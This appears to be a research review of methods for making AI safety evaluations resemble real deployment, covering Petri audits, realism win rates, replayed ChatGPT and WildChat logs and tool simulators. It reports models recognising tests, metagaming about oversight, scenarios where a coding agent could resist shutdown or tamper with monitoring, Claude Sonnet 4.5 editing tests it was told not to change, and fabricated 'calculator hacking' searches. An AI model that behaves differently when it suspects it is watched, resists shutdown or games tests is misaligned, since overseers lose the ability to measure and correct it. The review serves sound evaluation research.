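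Even for ordinary conversations, predicting a failure rate is easier than matching the text. The overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind of conversation, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 writing conversations and 30 of every 100,000 coding conversations. If a log is 80% writing and 20% coding, the overall rate is 14 per 100,000. If production traffic has the opposite mix, the rate is 26. The log's estimate is off by a factor of only 1.9, less than WildChat's mean error, even though someone could guess a conversation's source from its task alone and be right 80% of the time.

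Failure rates in logged and production conversations could match exactly even if a model could always tell the two apart. Suppose every logged conversation mentioned GPT-4 and every production conversation mentioned GPT-5. If the model behaved the same either way, the estimate from the logs would still be right. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise replayed private conversations as tests, but didn't report the same test for WildChat.

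In their other experiment, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long test conversations about serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. WildChat's everyday requests and Petri's invented scenarios have little in common, so the agreement probably reflects general differences in quality between the models. The judge may also favour models from its own company.

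A small difference in text between public logs and real deployment can cause a large error in estimated failure rates if failures are concentrated in one kind of conversation. Suppose a model invents figures only when it reads an attached spreadsheet, and 1% of its conversations include one. WildChat has no attachments, so the failure rate estimated from it would be zero even if the dataset matched the other 99% of conversations perfectly. OpenAI's comparison couldn't have revealed this error because its production sample left out conversations with attached files.

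## Making test conversations resemble real traffic

Replaying WildChat gives a rough forecast of how often a model will fail in production, but most safety tests contain no real conversations. A researcher or another model writes them, and models easily recognise them as tests. Developers have tried several ways to make tests look more like real traffic. These methods differ mainly in how much real material they use.

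| Method | What comes from real use | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding typos and casual wording | nothing | the subject, the plot and the setting |
| Rewriting prompts in a user's style | little or nothing | the task itself |
| Real first message, simulated rest | the opening | how the user reacts |
| Simulator trained on logs | habits of wording and behaviour | the scenario and any tools |
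| Real system prompts, tools and code | the setting | the user and the scenario |
| Replaying logged prefixes | everything up to the last user message | the software around the new reply |

### Casual wording and rewritten prompts

Much of this work concerns Anthropic's Petri tool, in which an auditor model tests another model, called the target. The auditor receives a seed, which is a short description of a scenario. It then plays the user, writes the system prompt and makes up the results of any tool calls.

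To measure realism, researchers often show a judge model one test transcript and one real one and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. If the judge can't tell the two apart, the win rate should be about 50%. A win rate of 5% means the judge chose the real transcript 95% of the time.

The easiest change is to tell the auditor to write casually. Menon and Aranguri (2026), in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, asked for casual language, an occasional typo and a remark about something unrelated. They also told the auditor to avoid words such as "test" and to add routine warnings about disk space and outdated software to the tool results. The auditor produced ten transcripts in which a coding agent could resist being shut down or tamper with monitoring. Two Claude models rated these and ten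 technical WildChat conversations one at a time. The highest average rating among the tests was no higher than the lowest among the WildChat conversations.

Adding typos didn't hide these tests from the judges, but the experiment had no typo-free version, so the effect of the typos is unknown. The judges could have relied on the shutdown alerts, or on the tools, which WildChat conversations almost never have.

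The same transcripts did much better when judged in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the test transcript as more realistic in 28% to 45% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 4% to 7%. Both favoured whichever transcript came second, Sonnet by 30 to 43 percentage points. Menon and Aranguri balanced the order, but if a judge often chooses by position, the win rate will still be closer to 50% than if it chose on realism alone.

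Rewriting test prompts can remove exam layout and stiff phrasing, which adding typos does not. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) rewrote prompts to raise their score on a probe that measures resemblance to deployment. Deceptive answers then fell by 29% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and hardly changed for the smaller of two open OpenAI models. The fall is surprising because the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test. The rewriting may also have changed the tasks, for example by reducing the incentive to lie.

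Rewriting only the system prompt seems to make tests only slightly harder to distinguish from deployment. When Nayan and colleagues tried it on 35 open models, the AUROC for distinguishing the two fell by at most 0.10.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) combines two kinds of rewriting. A classifier checks each message from the auditor before the target receives it and requests a new version if the message seems implausible. The researchers also revised the seeds by adding specific names and places and making opportunities to misbehave appear later and less obviously. For Claude models, the new seeds reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. The combined reduction is close to the 51% expected if the two worked independently (1 − 0.783 × 0.628), so they seem to fix mostly different problems.

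These figures come largely from what the target wrote, so they don't show how often it recognised a test without mentioning it. The revised scenarios also made the opportunities less obvious, and some targets missed them, so part of the apparent good behaviour came from a weaker test.

In a later method, described in *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* (2026), the auditor drafts a message, the target criticises its realism, and the auditor tries again. The target then chooses between the drafts. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and halved the score for unprompted mentions of testing. But the target also judged the win rate, so the auditor had already received feedback from its judge. Early experiments with other judges also showed gains, which suggests the improvement is partly genuine.

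### Real openings and simulators trained on logs

Starting a test conversation with a real user's first message gives the opening a realistic length, subject and spelling. A simulator writes the later user messages, which can still be too polite, complete or talkative. Messages after the first make up most user messages in WildChat, and an even larger share in a long test.

Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different user simulators and compared each with the untrained assistant on WildBench. The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 55.4% of comparisons. The win rate was 59.9% when the role-playing model continued from a real first message, 61.3% when it was given personality descriptions such as "be impatient", and 68.4% with a simulator trained on WildChat. Later messages therefore seem to matter more than the opening, though the experiment measured how useful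 the simulators were for training, not how easily a model could detect them.

The clearest evidence on detection comes from *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers had a model write a short description of each of many opening messages from WildChat. They then used the pairs to teach other models, which had only been pretrained, to turn a description into a message. They fine-tuned some of these generators and gave one examples in its prompt. The generators fooled a judge far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 did when asked to write realistic prompts.

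The researchers next gave Petri's auditor access to one of the generators for tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. For comparison, they chose 25 WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. The realism win rate for the first message rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate for whole conversations didn't improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts without the generator and 7% with it. It still cited the harmful subject and an overly neat story, such as a person in a mental-health crisis who tests the chatbot's reasoning step by step. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely a neat story. Neat stories therefore seem to be a real difference between the tests and WildChat, whereas harmful subjects also lead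 the judge to false alarms.

A generator trained on one log may not suit another kind of use. All the generators did worse on descriptions of 45 coding requests that one of the researchers had sent to Claude Code, and UserLM similarly did worse on customer-service tasks.

### Real system prompts, tools and code

A realistic user doesn't help much if the surrounding software looks fake. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that can make a model suspect a test. The environment can look wrong, for example when a tool returns implausible results. The task itself can also be suspicious, for example when it offers a chance to sabotage safety research.

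To study the environment alone, they inspected the requests that Claude Code sends and built a copy of its system prompt and tools. They summarised real coding sessions from their own staff and had Petri recreate the same tasks in the copy. Judge models then saw a real session and a recreated one, and had to identify which was the test. The best judge was right 62% of the time, and most of the others scored below 50%.

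If a judge scores further below 50% than chance would explain, it has detected a difference but misinterpreted it, and reversing its answers would make it a useful detector. The judges could still recognise the sabotage scenarios in the same environment, so realistic tools didn't make the task seem less suspicious.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In their audits, the target had to fix a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the judge's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 67.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rule against changing the tests about as often with the library as without it.

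The library helped much less when the target faced replacement by a newer model and could stop its own shutdown. With the original seed, the win rate was close to zero even with the library. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it to 19.3%.

Some of the remaining suspicion would also arise in real use. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real transcripts, it usually judged harmful WildChat conversations less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. A test of harmful requests can therefore look suspicious even if it perfectly copies real ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias.

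Newer versions of Petri can run a coding test inside the actual product software, using an add-on called Dish that is described in Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*. Dish supplies the real system prompt and surrounding program, while the auditor still writes the user's messages and the tool results. In *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, Dish raised the win rate for all five models, and combining it with the target's criticism worked best, but the win rates remained below 50%. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* also addresses the scenario, by having a model plan the files, tools and course of events before the auditor starts.

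### Replaying logged conversations

Deployment simulation uses a real user's words for the whole conversation. OpenAI had already worked on tests based on production conversations in a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, which supplied most of the categories of misaligned behaviour for the later study. Williams and colleagues describe the full method, published in June 2026, in five steps:

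1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in an environment that resembles the real product.
3. Use an automated audit to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs.
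5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the counts.

Replaying logged conversations with a new model removes nearly every difference on the user's side. The messages have real spelling, subjects and pasted text, and the mix of conversations matches recent traffic. Earlier replies are less realistic because the previous model wrote them, and users might have written different messages in response to the new one. Account details have also been deleted, and the tools and the software that generates the reply can differ from live use.

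The method is meant to forecast failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's existing set of difficult prompts did so for 7. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 7.

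Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as forecasting from the replays, because many rates barely changed. The worst replay forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described earlier. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

### How often GPT-5.2 took replays for tests

To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the replies in real conversations, replays and traditional tests. They then gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from production or an evaluation. Other monitors checked the reasoning that accompanied the replies. One looked for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and another looked for metagaming, which *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya,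 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. For example, reasoning about whether hidden checks will catch a false answer is metagaming, even if it doesn't address whether the conversation is a test.

| Source | Called an evaluation when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
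| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, programming | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, school mathematics competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private programming test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms in production mostly involved people informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments. These conversations can look exactly like tests, so a better detector wouldn't necessarily avoid these errors.

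The 26.80% figure for scheming tests depends heavily on one dataset. In a test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 transcripts, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested 43.68% of the time. It never mentioned this in eight of the other 14 datasets. Yet when asked, the detector classified at least 99.66% of the transcripts in each of the 15 datasets as evaluations.

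### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replays are harder when a model does more than write text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other services. The results of those calls depend on the state of the files and services at the time, which researchers may be unable to restore. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

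Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They started with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 through Codex, and had GPT-5.5 take over at the last user message. For each action by GPT-5.5, the tool simulator had to produce a plausible result. It had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a result when GPT-5.5 made the same call, including any temporary failure
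- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services, to find out what a request would probably have returned

Another GPT-5.4 judge then received the conversation so far and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Over eight rounds, the researchers had alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's, so the final simulator faced a stronger judge than the original.

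The original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different approach. If GPT-5.5 opens the same file as GPT-5.4 did, the simulator can return the same contents. But if GPT-5.5 tries to contact a service that nobody used in the original session, the simulator has to rely on the other aids or guess.

### What "indistinguishable" means

The evidence supports only the claim that, without labelled examples, GPT-5.2 classified replays and real conversations as tests at almost the same rate. OpenAI's summary goes further and describes the replays as "potentially indistinguishable from deployment to the model".

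Even those rates probably differ by more than chance. With about 300,000 real conversations and 224,000 replays, the gap of 0.26 percentage points is about four standard errors if the conversations are independent. But the gap is almost useless for detection. Guessing "real" whenever GPT-5.2 labeled a conversation a test, and "replay" otherwise, would be right only 50.1% of the time.

The way the two sets were built also makes the near-equality less surprising. Both contain real users' messages, which appear to cause most of the false alarms. A school assignment, for example, looks like a test in both the original conversation and its replay. GPT-5.2 also wrote the final replies in both sets and the earlier replies in the conversations chosen for replay. When OpenAI uses the method before a release, the earlier replies come from an older model. That change of model is a possible cue that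 this experiment left out, although Li and colleagues had found that the source of the replies affects how realistic a transcript seems.

Even if GPT-5.2 mistakes replays and real conversations for tests at the same rate, a trained classifier might still tell them apart. Suppose every replay contained a particular search error and only 1% of real conversations did. GPT-5.2 might treat the error as normal and label 5% of each set as tests. A classifier trained on labelled examples could use the error to identify the source 99.5% of the time, given equal numbers of each.

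OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the replay environment differed from the real product in some ways. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, to separate the effect of the software from the effect of changes in what users asked. They concluded that with perfect software, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the software must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the cause was a different system for generating replies, which they have since fixed. A single conversation would seldom reveal such a difference, because calculator hacking is rare, but a comparison of 100,000 replies would.

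The fall in the judge's accuracy to near chance in the paired coding test is more persuasive than the matching false-alarm rates. The paired test is a stricter check of whether the sources differ, because the judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same conversation. Shared subjects and wording couldn't have produced the result, and the judge could recognise a poor simulation, having identified the basic one 88.4% of the time.

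Still, the score of 49.5% depends on one judge model and its instructions, and it may partly reflect the judge's limits. A judge that always chose the second continuation would also score about 50% when the order is random, however different the two were. The real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. Two models usually write somewhat differently, so a strong detector might have separated the pairs by style alone.

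A stronger test would be to train a classifier on thousands of labelled replays and real conversations, then measure its AUROC on users who appear in neither training set. The test should include replays in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A trained classifier would have an advantage over the model being tested, which normally gets no labelled replays. If several such classifiers failed, that would be good evidence that the sources are hard to distinguish. Success would show only that usable differences exist, so researchers could then check the tested model's activations to see whether it had picked them up on its own.

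### Objections to replaying conversations

Replays mostly contain ordinary requests, but the worst failures may happen only when the model has an unusual opportunity, such as access to a company's security system. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and a 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30 million. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

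Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If 1% of real conversations involve passwords, researchers could take half their sample from that group, then multiply its failure rate by 0.01 to get its contribution to the overall failure rate. Researchers then need fewer samples to find rare failures, but only if someone knows which conversations are risky and the log contains them. Developers still need invented scenarios to test what a model would do with a new ability that no earlier user had access to.

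Private data is another obstacle. An outside auditor can't replay ChatGPT conversations, and WildChat is a less accurate substitute. Organisations can collect their own staff's sessions, as Souly and colleagues did, but these cover a narrow range of work. Better public logs would help, particularly ones that include tools and files, though users would have to agree to publish more sensitive material.

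The method also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to the new model or whether a small mistake would grow over several turns. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. A replay can start late in a long conversation, and a single turn by a coding agent may involve many actions, but the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier replies. Extending the conversation would require a simulated user, whose messages could again reveal to the model that it's being tested.
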